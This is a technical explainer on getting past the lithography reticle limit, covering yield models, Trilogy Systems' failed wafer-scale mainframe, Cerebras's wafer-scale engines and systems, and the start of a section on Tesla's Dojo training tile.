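# Wafer-scale chips and system-on-wafer packaging as a way past the reticle limit

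## The reticle limit and what a designer can do about it

In chipmaking, a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The largest area it can print in one exposure is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. This is the reticle limit, and it caps the size of an ordinary chip. Large AI models need far more arithmetic and memory than one such chip can offer, so most AI hardware spreads the work over many chips. The usual product is a rack-scale system, in which dozens of separately packaged processors share fast links. The best-known example is Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 graphics processors (GPUs). A few designs instead make the processor roughly as large as the wafer, including one sold by the California company Cerebras.

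Whether a whole wafer is a better way past the limit than a rack of chips is mostly an engineering question about how fast data moves and how much of it fits. The answer also matters commercially. In January 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement worth over $10 billion for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). It matters to regulators too, because US export controls score hardware chip by chip, and thresholds that suit a chip the size of a postage stamp may give odd results when one chip covers most of a wafer.

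### From mask to die

The pattern for one layer of a chip sits on a plate called a mask or reticle. A lithography machine projects light through the mask, shrinks the image, prints it on the light-sensitive wafer, then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, according to *Lithography principles* by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced of these machines. Each copy fills one field, and *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the grid of fields on a wafer at about 12 wide and 10 tall. An advanced chip needs several dozen masks, so the foundry repeats the printing process over about ten weeks. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies along the scribe lines, the narrow strips between the fields.

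The limit of 858 square millimetres comes from the mask. Its pattern area measures 104 by 132 millimetres, and the optics shrink the image fourfold in each direction, to 26 by 33. A bigger mask would raise the limit, but the industry has long treated the six-inch plate as fixed. Engineers from ASML and the optics maker Zeiss assumed in SPIE's *Improving the resolution of extreme-UV lithography scanners* that changing the mask size would not be worthwhile.

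The newest machines, called "High-NA" tools, make the limit tighter. They use light from a wider range of angles to print finer features. At the old fourfold reduction, those angles would cast shadows across the mask, so High-NA tools use an eightfold reduction in one direction. That halves the field to 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 square millimetres. Intel already uses High-NA tools for certain layers of some laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that prints most advanced AI chips, plans to start using them in 2030. To print a High-NA layer across a full-sized die, a designer has to stitch two half fields together.

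In September 2026 TSMC and ASML changed course and began an initiative for 12-inch masks, which ASML (2026) expects to remove the need for stitching. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and to be ready for production by 2033. Even then, according to TechSpot, the machines would handle chips about as large as today's biggest, so designers working on processors now cannot wait for a higher limit.

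### Yield

A larger field would not be enough anyway, because silicon has defects. A particle or a flaw in one processing step can ruin the circuit where it lands. Yield is the share of dies that work, and the simplest estimate of it is the Poisson formula, which IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* sets out:

Y = e^(−A·D₀)

Here A is the area of the die and D₀ is the average number of defects per unit area. The formula assumes that defects occur independently and at random. If we divide the die into n tiny squares, each has a chance A·D₀/n of containing a defect. The chance that none has a defect is (1 − A·D₀/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−A·D₀) as n grows.

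A density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre is realistic for a mature process. TSMC reported 0.09 for its 7-nanometre process in 2019, according to AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, and Cerebras's *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) uses 0.1 for the 5-nanometre process TSMC uses to make Cerebras's wafers. At that density, a die at the reticle limit has 0.86 defects on average, and about 42% of such dies have none. Cerebras's uncut wafer, a square of 46,225 square millimetres, would have about 46 defects on average and a roughly 1 in 10²⁰ chance of having none.

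That last number is too pessimistic, because real defects cluster. When several defects land on the same die, more of the other dies survive. Cost models such as the one in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) therefore use a negative binomial formula, commonly written Y = (1 + A·D₀/α)^(−α), where a small α means strong clustering. With α set at 3 for illustration, the reticle-sized die yields 47%, and about one wafer in 4,400 has no defects, which is still far too few to be practical. But both formulas assume that a single defect ruins a die. Makers of large chips build in spare cores and switch off the damaged ones, and a wafer-scale chip depends entirely on that technique.

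The conventional remedy is to split a design into smaller dies. In a SemiAnalysis example that assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a wafer of 800-square-millimetre dies yields 30 good ones. Each die could be replaced by two of 432 square millimetres, which includes 8% extra silicon for the link between them. A wafer yields 79 good dies of this size, enough for 39 products. The saving can vanish, however, if the smaller dies fit poorly in the exposure field. In the example they are 13.5 millimetres wide, so only one fits in each 26-millimetre-wide field and the machine has to make 1.875 times as many exposures. The foundry therefore charges more for the wafer, and the silicon for a two-die product costs $541 before packaging, against $567 for the single large die. SemiAnalysis chose this die shape deliberately and calls it a worst case.

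### Ways past the limit

Designers have four ways to build a processor larger than one exposure can print. The methods differ mainly in where the processor is cut and what replaces the wires that each cut removes.

The most common approach is to put several dies in one package, side by side on a carrier with fine wiring. *Wafer-scale Computing*, a survey by Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023), sorts the carriers by material. Organic boards are cheap but allow few connections. Silicon carriers allow many more but cost much more, while deposited layers of metal wiring cost less than silicon and hold fewer wires. The savings from the better yield of smaller dies have to cover the cost of packaging and of the extra area that each die needs for its connections. *CATCH*, by Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025), is an open-source cost model of this trade-off. TSMC already mass-produces packages 5.5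 times the reticle limit and plans one 14 times the limit for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026).

A rack can combine more silicon than a single package without any change to the chips. Each package is an ordinary product, operators can replace one that fails, and software can divide a model among all their memories. The drawback is that data must cross a board or a cable to get from one package to the next.

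The remaining approaches build systems the size of a wafer. In system-on-wafer packaging, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies, tests them, discards the bad ones and mounts the rest, called "known good dies", on a wafer-sized carrier that wires them together. Tesla's Dojo tile joined 25 dies of 645 square millimetres each, for 16,125 square millimetres of silicon. Cerebras instead keeps the dies together on the wafer. TSMC prints 84 identical fields in a 12 by 7 grid and runs wires across the scribe lines, where a saw would normally cut (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, SemiAnalysis). This makes the links as short as possible, but the manufacturer can't discard a defective field.

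It is not obvious whether short links or the freedom to discard faulty dies matters more. *Theseus* (2024) compared the two approaches in modelled designs for language-model work. Links between separately mounted dies took more area and power than stitched ones, but the version with tested dies still performed better and used less power overall, because its designers could rely on every die. The best designs in the model also used fields of only 50 to 60% of the reticle limit, since larger fields needed more spare cores. Cerebras's fields, at about 550 square millimetres, are 64% of the limit. These results are a reason to take system-on-wafer packaging seriously, but they come from a simulation and don't prove that a product built that way would do better.

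Size alone will soon not be enough to distinguish a wafer-sized processor from a very large ordinary package. Hu and colleagues count anything above 10,000 square millimetres as wafer-scale, whatever the assembly method, and TSMC's planned 14-reticle package has a carrier of about 12,000 square millimetres.

### What distance costs

The reason to keep silicon together is that moving data takes energy and time. To send a bit, a circuit has to charge a wire, and a longer wire takes more of both. A bit that leaves the chip also has to pass through a transmitter, a solder joint, a stretch of board or cable, and a receiver at the far end. The transmitter and receiver take up silicon as well. Xie and colleagues put a high-speed transmitter-receiver block at 1 to 3 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre process.

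SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute*, an article on software for wafer-sized processors, estimates that moving a bit takes roughly tens of picojoules (trillionths of a joule) between conventional dies and tenths of a picojoule between neighbouring parts of a wafer. Moving one terabyte per second (8 trillion bits per second) would therefore draw 80 watts at 10 picojoules per bit and 0.8 watts at 0.1. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and elsewhere the article puts the advantage over board-level links at 10 to 100 times.

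Distance also slows communication within a wafer. Data crosses the grid of cores by hopping from neighbour to neighbour, so a message between opposite corners of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid makes about 2,000 hops. According to SIGOPS, accessing a distant core's memory is roughly 1,000 times slower than accessing a core's own. Software therefore runs faster on a wafer if it keeps related data close together than if it treats all the wafer's memory as one pool.

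The benefit of faster links depends on the workload. Hu and colleagues modelled the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in groups of 256. Raising the bandwidth between GPUs in a group from 900 gigabytes to 2 terabytes per second cut the calculated training time by 36.9%. This gain came from faster links between separate GPUs, so a rack, like a wafer, could in principle achieve it.

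### Memory and bandwidth

AI processors use two main kinds of fast memory. SRAM is made of the same kind of transistors as the processor, typically six per bit, and sits beside the arithmetic circuits. It is very fast but takes up a lot of area. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of DRAM chips next to the processor in the same package. It is slower but holds far more. Cerebras's third-generation wafer, the WSE-3, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. One HBM stack holds 36 gigabytes, Xie and colleagues note, and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU has eight stacks, for a total of 288 gigabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits in the HBM of one such GPU but needs the SRAM of four WSE-3 wafers.

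"Bandwidth" can refer to several different paths, and their figures differ so much that a comparison means little unless the reader knows which path each figure describes. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor reads its own memory. The WSE-3's advertised memory bandwidth is 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) per second, enough to read all 44 gigabytes of its memory in about two microseconds. This is the total for 900,000 cores, each reading its own slice of about 49 kilobytes, and no single core reads the whole memory at close to that speed.

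Cores exchange data over the on-wafer fabric, a grid of short wires and routers. When two neighbouring cores each hold part of a sum, one sends its part across a single link and the other adds the two. Off-wafer bandwidth is the rate at which data enters or leaves the wafer. It is 150 gigabytes per second for the WSE-3, compared with 900 for a single Blackwell GPU's link to the rest of its rack. At 150 gigabytes per second, filling the wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory from outside takes about 0.3 seconds, some 140,000 times as long as reading the same data from that memory.

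A machine's bisection bandwidth is the total bandwidth of the links that cross a line dividing it into equal halves. In a 4 by 4 grid of cores, with links of one gigabyte per second between neighbours, 4 of the 24 links cross the middle, so the bisection bandwidth is 4 gigabytes per second in each direction. An 8 by 8 grid has four times as many cores and 112 links, but only 8 links cross the middle. For work in which every part must exchange data with every other part, bisection bandwidth matters more than the total bandwidth of all the links.

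### Arithmetic, and the two phases of a language model

Vendors state arithmetic speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A dense figure counts operations when the processor works through every number. A sparse figure also counts the multiplications by zero that the processor skips, so if seven of eight weights are zero, the hardware does one multiplication and the vendor counts eight. Cerebras advertises a sparse figure of 125 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) for the WSE-3, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* found no published dense equivalent. Xie and colleagues attribute the figure to an assumed ratio of eight to one, which makes the dense speed 15.6 petaflops. Nvidia's sparse figures usually assume two to one, so comparing the advertised numbers overstates the wafer's relative speed by a factor of four.

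Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* advertises 250 petaflops for the newer WSE-3 Turbo, and this figure needs the same care. Gear Live reported in August 2026 that the Turbo is the same silicon with the same SRAM, running at twice the clock speed. If the ratio of advertised to dense speed has not changed, its dense speed is about 31 petaflops.

How much of that arithmetic a language model can use depends on whether it is in prefill or decode. In prefill, the model reads the prompt and can process all the tokens (words or pieces of words) together. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the weights. A request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer takes one or a few large passes, then about 200 small ones.

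The system stores each token's intermediate results, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Suppose a model has 80 layers and stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each. Every token then adds 80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from AI coding tools and found a median input of about 96,300 tokens. In this example, a request of that length would fill nearly 32 gigabytes, most of a wafer's SRAM, before counting the weights. Some recent models compress the cache heavily and need much less.

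Arithmetic intensity ties these quantities together. It is the number of operations that a calculation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. For the multiplication of an M by K matrix with a K by N matrix, at b bytes per number, Xie and colleagues give it as

2·M·N·K / ((M·K + K·N + M·N)·b)

In a language model, M is the number of tokens in the pass. If K and N are both 4,096 and each number takes two bytes, a prefill pass over 4,096 tokens has an intensity of about 1,365 operations per byte, compared with about 1 for a single user's decode step, where M is 1.

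Hardware has a matching ratio, its peak arithmetic divided by its memory bandwidth. A calculation with a lower ratio leaves arithmetic units idle while they wait for data. Xie and colleagues calculate a ratio of 0.74 for the WSE-3, while the ratio for GPUs with HBM is climbing past 1,000. On the single-user decode step, the wafer can in theory run at its full dense speed, while a GPU with a ratio of 1,000 reaches about a thousandth of its peak. Both speeds are upper limits because they exclude the time data spends crossing the fabric or a network.

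GPU operators narrow the gap by batching, or decoding for many users in the same pass so that each weight read serves all of them. With 64 users, the intensity in the example rises to about 62. Each user also needs a separate KV cache, which fits far more easily in a GPU's 288 gigabytes than in a wafer's 44.

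## Cerebras: making one chip from a whole wafer

Engineers were trying to build wafer-sized chips decades before Cerebras. The best-known attempt was by Trilogy Systems, a California company that Gene Amdahl started around 1980 with his son Carl and the finance executive Clifford Madden. Amdahl had been chief architect of IBM's System/360 mainframe and then built a successful business selling faster, IBM-compatible machines. Trilogy never sold a computer, and Cerebras later had to solve many of the same problems.

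### Trilogy Systems

Trilogy planned mainframes two to four times as fast as IBM's fastest. Mainframes of the era spread their logic over many small chips, and passing signals between chips took time. Trilogy wanted to replace about 120 of those chips with one square chip, 6 centimetres on a side, according to The Chip Letter's *Wafer Scale*. At the time, manufacturers could reliably make chips only about 6 millimetres on a side, so Trilogy's chip would have had about a hundred times the area.

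Carl Amdahl expected each chip to have 300 to 400 defects, so Trilogy's design had three copies of every gate, the basic unit of logic. In the version Trilogy patented, the three copies vote, so a single bad copy can't change the result. In Amdahl and Anderson's *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Gene Amdahl described a stronger version in which engineers would test the copies and disconnect the bad ones, so the gate would work unless all three were faulty.

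Keeping three copies of each gate works much better if engineers can disconnect the bad copies than if the chip relies on voting. Suppose a chip has 30,000 gates, within the range Trilogy planned, and 350 defects each destroy one of the 90,000 copies at random. The chance p that a given copy is bad is then about 0.4%. Voting fails when at least two of a gate's three copies are bad, with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. This gives about 1.4 failed gates per chip, and only about a quarter of chips would have none. If engineers can disconnect the bad copies, the probability falls to p³, or about 0.002 failed gates per chip. In theory, disconnecting bad copies could handle the defects Trilogy expected, but it required three times as many gates as the computer used.

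The worst problems were in manufacturing. Amdahl had planned to pay a semiconductor company to make the chips, but some of the steps were non-standard, so Trilogy's president decided to build a plant. Heavy rain delayed construction, and a faulty air-conditioning system ruined a clean room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gene Amdahl dies at 92; chief architect of IBM’s mainframe computers* (2015). Engineers laid down enough metal to distribute the power. But they couldn't completely stop etching fluid from leaking through the layers of wiring, and spare gates are little help if a leak damages wiring they share.

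Amdahl said the team had successfully made three-quarters of a wafer. He estimated that two more rounds of masks and tests would take about 24 months, which was also how long the remaining money would last. Trilogy would then have had a working chip but no money to turn it into a product.

By the time Trilogy shelved its mainframe in 1984, investors had put in over $250 million, the company had repeatedly missed deadlines, and a rival IBM machine was much closer to completion, according to Murdoch in *Big Brother comes to town*. This competition made the decision easier. Some analysts thought the failure had been inevitable because Trilogy was trying to invent a new kind of chip and a new computer at once. Amdahl drew a narrower lesson, telling Anderson that if he could start again, he would first offer a chipmaker enough money to solve the non-standard steps. Cerebras did something similar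 with TSMC.

### Printing and wiring the wafer

Cerebras introduced its first Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE) in 2019. Its manufacture is unusual because wires connect the 84 printed fields. On an ordinary wafer, the scribe lines, which are the strips between dies, hold test structures and form a barrier around each die. According to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, TSMC extended its metal layers across these strips and overlaps the exposures at the connections so that the wires of one field join those of the next. Signals between fields travel less than a millimetre, and the links work the same way as those inside a field.

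Every wire at the right-hand edge of a field has to meet a wire at the left-hand edge of the field to its right, and the top and bottom edges have to match in the same way. Repeating one pattern across the whole wafer meets this requirement.

The pattern consists of thousands of copies of one small core. A WSE-3 core has an arithmetic unit, 48 kilobytes of SRAM and a router that exchanges 32-bit messages with its four neighbours, according to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026). The cores share no cache or main memory. Each takes up about 0.05 square millimetres, and a field holds about 11,500 of them.

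### Tolerating defects

To show how little the 46 or so defects expected on a WSE-3 matter, Cerebras compared the wafer with one carrying 72 dies the size of Nvidia's H100 GPU. Both chips can switch off a faulty core, so the comparison depends on how much silicon goes with it:

- On the WSE-3, 46 defects each disable a core of about 0.05 square millimetres, for a total of 2.2 square millimetres.
- On the GPU wafer, 58,608 square millimetres of silicon has about 59 defects. If each disables a core of 6.2 square millimetres, the total is about 361.

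The second total is 164 times the first, and *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) uses the same ratio. This ratio is too high because the GPU wafer has more silicon, and adjusting for that lowers it to about 129. The figure of 6.2 square millimetres per core is also too high, because the H100's 144 cores would then cover 893 square millimetres, which is more than the whole 814-square-millimetre die. Cerebras acknowledges that the true size is probably smaller and that caches and other circuits may fill up to half of a chip. If cores fill half of the H100, each is about 2.8 square millimetres and only half of the defects hit a core. The loss is then about 83 square millimetres, still nearly 40 times the loss on the Cerebras wafer.

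Defects account for very little of the silicon that either product leaves unused, though. Cerebras builds about 970,000 cores on each wafer and uses 900,000 (93%), which leaves some 3,300 square millimetres of cores switched off. Nvidia enables 132 of the H100's 144 cores (92%). Cerebras loses more area to the chip's shape than to disabled cores, because a square cut from a round wafer leaves large unused segments at the sides. Its square has 21% less area than the 72 GPU dies that would fit on the same wafer. Small cores make it possible to sell a chip of this size, but they don't give Cerebras more usable silicon per wafer than Nvidia gets.

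When a core is dead, the wafer's configurable links bypass it and connect a nearby spare, so every wafer provides software with the same complete grid. The driver sets up this remapping, according to SIGOPS. WikiChip Fuse reported that spares made up 1 to 1.5% of the cores in the first generation, and that Cerebras left unused spares switched off. Hu and colleagues note that designers usually keep the network largely separate from the cores. A fault in a core's arithmetic unit then needn't block the messages passing through its router.

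The WSE-3 has about 1,500 unused cores for every expected defect. A spare has to be close to the core it replaces, or the new links would be slow, so Cerebras probably needs many spares, spread across the wafer. They add less than 8% to the number of cores in use, while Trilogy's scheme added 200% to its gates. A mainframe's circuits do many different jobs, so each needs its own backup, whereas Cerebras's cores are identical and one spare can replace any of its neighbours.

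Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras also orders a new set of masks for the upper metal layers of each batch of wafers, to change the wiring around defective cores. One set can serve a whole batch because wafers in the same batch differ less from each other than from wafers in other batches. But dust lands in different places on every wafer, so the masks presumably deal with weaknesses that recur across a batch, and the configurable links handle the rest. The extra masks add significantly to the cost of the wafers.

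Xie and colleagues reported that nearly 100% of TSMC's wafers were good enough for a production server. Cerebras was more cautious in its 2025 article, conceding that a cluster of defects could overwhelm the spares and disable a whole chip, and that even fault-tolerant chips don't yield close to 100% in practice.

### Power, heat and expansion

A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts at roughly one volt. Power is voltage times current, so the wafer needs about 25,000 amperes. The power lost as heat on the way to the wafer is the square of the current times the resistance of the path. If that resistance were one millionth of an ohm, the current would waste 625 watts. Delivering the same 25 kilowatts at 50 volts over that path would take only 500 amperes and waste a quarter of a watt.

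The CS-3, the system that houses the WSE-3, therefore keeps the voltage high until the current is almost at the wafer. Its power supplies deliver 50 volts to 12 boards, which step the voltage down to 12. Each board feeds a row of seven converters mounted on the far side of the main circuit board from the wafer. The 84 converters, one for each printed field, each supply about 300 amperes at one volt. The current runs straight through the main board because, as WikiChip Fuse explains, a board can't hold enough copper to carry it sideways from the edges to the middle of a wafer. Feeding a wafer from its edges would also make it more vulnerable to a failed power path, and Hu and colleagues point out that such designs need redundant paths to limit the area that loses power.

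Nearly all of that power becomes heat, about 54 watts per square centimetre of wafer. Cerebras ruled out air cooling. The heat spreaders in air-cooled GPU servers contain a fluid that evaporates over the hot chip, condenses elsewhere and seeps back through a wick. Xie and colleagues write that over a chip 21.5 centimetres wide, the wick would dry out before the fluid returned.

The CS-3 instead presses a copper plate against the wafer and pumps water through fine channels in the back of the plate. It needs about 100 litres a minute, or 4 litres a minute per kilowatt, compared with about 1.5 in the reference design for Nvidia's NVL72. At that flow, the water warms by less than 4°C on the way through. The water also has to start cooler, at about 21°C, while the NVL72 can use water at up to 45°C. In many climates, outside air can cool water to 45°C for much of the year, but cooling it to 21°C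 usually takes refrigeration. Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma has a 6,000-ton chiller plant, which uses electricity on top of the wafer's 25 kilowatts.

Heat also makes the wafer and its circuit board expand by different amounts. Silicon typically expands by about 3 parts per million per degree, and a circuit board by about 15. If both warm by 50 degrees, the board grows about 0.13 millimetres more than the wafer across the wafer's width. An ordinary package solders the chip in place, and on this scale the strain would crack it. Cerebras put a flexible connector between wafer and board that absorbs the movement while keeping thousands of contacts closed. On the wafer's other side, the copper plate has a polished face that slides against the silicon without losing contact. Cerebras had to develop the tools to align and assemble these layers, because no standard package or packaging equipment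 fitted a wafer.

The silicon is therefore a small part of the cost. Xie and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion memory server cost about $450,000, compared with about $20,000 for a standard 5-nanometre wafer. Custom masks add to the wafer's cost, and the power converters cost nearly as much as Cerebras pays TSMC.

### Four versions of the wafer

Cerebras has built three generations of the WSE, and in August 2026 it introduced the WSE-3 Turbo, a faster version of the third. In the table, the WSE-1 figures come from Cerebras's *Software Co-design for the First Wafer-Scale Processor (and Beyond)* (2020), and most of the figures for the later chips come from ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026). The first two power figures are for complete systems and come from *Fast Stencil-Code Computation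 on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (2020) and Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. The performance figures are Cerebras's specifications, not independent measurements.

| | WSE-1 | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 16 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm |
| Transistors | 1.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 4 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Cores in use | 400,000 | 850,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
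| SRAM | 18 GB | 40 GB | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 9 PB/s | 20 PB/s | 21 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| On-wafer fabric bandwidth | 12.5 PB/s | 27.5 PB/s | 26.8 PB/s | 53.5 PB/s |
| Power | 20 kW (system) | 23 kW (system) | 25–27 kW | Undisclosed |

The WSE-1's core count in the table looks rounded up. *TensorFlow as a DSL for stencil-based computation* (2022) gives 4,539 cores per field, or 381,276 on the wafer. Sources often give fabric bandwidth in bits rather than bytes. The 215 petabytes per second listed for the WSE-3 in *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* is eight times the figure in the table and should probably be petabits.

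The Turbo uses the same silicon as the WSE-3 but raises the clock from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz, according to an analysis by The Register cited in The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. The Next Web puts the Turbo's dense speed at 25 petaflops instead of 31. The lower figure assumes the ten-to-one sparse-to-dense ratio that Cerebras used for the WSE-2, so it may be based on an old convention.

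A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to V²f, where V is the voltage and f the clock frequency, so doubling the frequency at the same voltage doubles the power. Chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, though, and a rise of just 10% would make the increase 2.4-fold. Cerebras says its new system delivers nearly twice the power at almost the same voltage, from which ServeTheHome inferred about 54 kilowatts per wafer. The Register estimated 120 to 140 kilowatts for a complete rack of three wafers, which is at most 47 kilowatts per wafer, so at least one of these estimates is wrong.

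### The CS-4 rack

At one volt, doubling the power doubles the current, and doubling the current through the same path wastes four times as much energy. The CS-4, the system built for the Turbo, therefore has a much shorter path. Its last converters are about 0.5 millimetres from the wafer, compared with about 50 millimetres in a conventional GPU system, according to Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), and the current no longer passes through a circuit board on the final stretch. Cerebras calls these AC/DC converters, but ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes them as DC-DC. DC-DC fits the design better, because the power supplies at the front of the rack already convert alternating current to direct current at 54.5 volts.

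A CS-3 holds one wafer, and a CS-4 is a full rack with three. Each wafer and its cooling and network connections sit at the back in a removable unit that Cerebras calls a "backpack". Up to 30 power-supply modules for each backpack sit at the front, away from the water. A technician can swap a backpack without draining the rack, and sensors can cut its power if they detect a leak or condensation. Xie and colleagues expected the CS-4 to need only about 1.5 to 1.7 litres of water a minute per kilowatt, so operators could use the same pumps and pipes as for Nvidia's racks.

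The wafers can communicate through Ethernet switches or directly with each other in a chain. Cerebras says the delay between wafers is 2 microseconds over the direct links, down from 5 in the CS-3. Cerebras plans to reuse the rack design, Nexus, for at least two more generations.

### Why the memory stopped growing

The WSE-2 had 2.2 times as much SRAM as the WSE-1. The WSE-3 has only 10% more SRAM than the WSE-2, even though it has about 50% more transistors. Foundries can still shrink the circuits that do arithmetic, but SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process has the same SRAM cell size as its 5-nanometre process, according to Xie and colleagues, who expect little improvement from the 2-nanometre generation.

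Every chip designer has this problem, but it hurts Cerebras more than most because SRAM is the wafer's main memory and already takes up about half of its area. The wafer can't get any larger, so more SRAM would mean fewer arithmetic circuits. By proportion, a wafer filled entirely with SRAM would hold about 88 gigabytes, less than a third of the HBM attached to one Blackwell Ultra GPU.

A newer process could give Cerebras faster or more efficient cores, but a customer whose model doesn't fit in 44 gigabytes would still need about as many wafers. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues predicted that the next system would keep the WSE-3 and run it faster, and three months later the Turbo did that.

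### Why so few links leave the wafer

The WSE-3 has twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet connections, which give it 150 gigabytes per second of off-wafer bandwidth. A wafer has 860 millimetres of edge, so this is only about 0.17 gigabytes per second per millimetre. The Turbo doubles both the bandwidth, to 300 gigabytes per second, and the arithmetic speed, so its off-wafer bandwidth per operation is no higher.

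The obvious remedy, adding more high-speed transmitters and receivers around the edge, would waste area on the wafer. Xie and colleagues explain that all 84 fields have to be identical, so a transmitter printed in one field must be printed in every other. In a grid of 12 by 7, only 34 fields touch the outside, and the transmitters in the other 50 would connect to nothing. If each field had ten transmitter-receiver blocks of 2 square millimetres each, the blocks would take up 1,680 square millimetres across the wafer, of which at least 1,000 would be wasted.

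These blocks would also interrupt the fabric, because each one would leave a hole in the grid of cores that messages have to go around. Their analogue circuits are sensitive to electrical noise from nearby digital logic, so they need empty space around them. Enough detours would slow the short links that justify building a wafer-scale chip.

Cerebras could in principle use a second mask for the fields at the edge. The lithography machine would then have to change masks partway through each wafer, and the wires of the two patterns would have to meet exactly at the scribe lines. Xie and colleagues consider the risk to the manufacturing process too high. System-on-wafer packaging avoids this problem, because a manufacturer can make the input and output dies separately and mount them only at the edge.

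### Plans for more memory and bandwidth

Cerebras plans a new wafer for the CS-5 in 2027. Its announced targets for the system include up to 10,000 tokens per second for a single user on some smaller models, but its August 2026 presentation gave no SRAM capacity or off-wafer bandwidth. If the new wafer keeps the same balance of memory and logic, a more advanced process won't give it much more SRAM.

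The CS-6 is a more radical attempt to solve the memory problem. Cerebras has been working on it since 2024 and plans to stack DRAM on top of the wafer, with dense vertical connections between the two. ServeTheHome understands that Cerebras would then cut back the SRAM and use the space for arithmetic. Cerebras expects customers to need about a tenth as much equipment to run a given model.

Whether the CS-6 would be as fast as today's wafers depends on the vertical connections. To match the bandwidth of the WSE-3's SRAM, each square millimetre of the stack would have to deliver about 450 gigabytes per second. Cerebras hasn't published the stack's bandwidth, and ServeTheHome found the presentation short on detail. The CS-6 could need less bandwidth if the remaining SRAM held the data that the cores use most often, but it would then have to move data between two kinds of memory, which current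 wafers avoid.

Xie and colleagues doubt both the schedule and the feasibility. Manufacturers routinely bond wafers together, but they normally cut the bonded wafers into small chips and can throw away the bad ones. Cerebras would have to keep the whole stack. The two wafers must bond evenly as contact spreads across them, and stay bonded as they heat and cool. Makers of smaller SRAM-based processors have an easier version of the same task. Nvidia, for example, plans to stack extra SRAM on a future chip that uses technology from the start-up Groq.

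To increase bandwidth, Cerebras is working with the optical-networking company Ranovus on another bonded wafer, filled with optical transmitters. Light would leave through the top of the stack, so the number of links would no longer depend on the length of the wafer's edge, and the processor's fields could stay identical. But optical parts work only within a narrow range of temperatures, and these would be pressed against a wafer giving off tens of kilowatts of heat. The design would also require aligning many optical fibres very precisely with the wafer, which engineers are still working out how to do for ordinary chips. Cerebras told SemiAnalysis that language models don't need the extra bandwidth and that the optical wafer is meant for scientific computing. The company did not include it in the plans it presented for the CS-5 and CS-6.

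## Tesla's Dojo training tile: twenty-five dies on one carrier

Tesla designed its Dojo supercomputer to train the neural networks behind its driver-assistance software on video from its cars. Dojo's building block was the training tile, a wafer-sized processor that joined 25 separate dies on one carrier. Tesla's engineers described the tile in two presentations at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, in 2022. They gave specifications but no training times or comparisons with GPUs on a real workload.

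### The D1 die

TSMC made the D1 processor die on its 7-nanometre process. The die has an area of 645 square millimetres, three-quarters of the reticle limit, and contains 354 cores in a grid, according to Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma's *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer*. Each core is a complete small computer with 1.25 megabytes of SRAM, about 26 times as much as a core on Cerebras's WSE-3. Together, the D1's cores have about 440 megabytes.

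Tesla rated the D1 at 362 dense teraflops in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Each core multiplies small matrices in blocks of 8 by 8 by 4, which takes 256 multiplications and 256 additions per clock cycle. At 2 gigahertz, the chip's 354 cores can therefore perform 354 × 512 × 2 billion, or about 362 trillion, operations per second. *The Microarchitecture of DOJO, Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer* (Talpes, Sarma and colleagues, IEEE Micro, 2023) gives the same speed, core count and memory.

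The D1 has 576 communication channels spread over its four edges, and each edge carries 2 terabytes per second. It has no memory of its own beyond the SRAM.

### The tile

Tesla arranged 25 tested D1 dies in a 5 by 5 square on a carrier made with an early form of TSMC's system-on-wafer packaging. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive*, Tesla could not use TSMC's other advanced packages because at the time they could hold only two or three reticles' worth of silicon. The carrier also has 40 small input and output dies, which works out to two for each of the 20 outer D1 edges.

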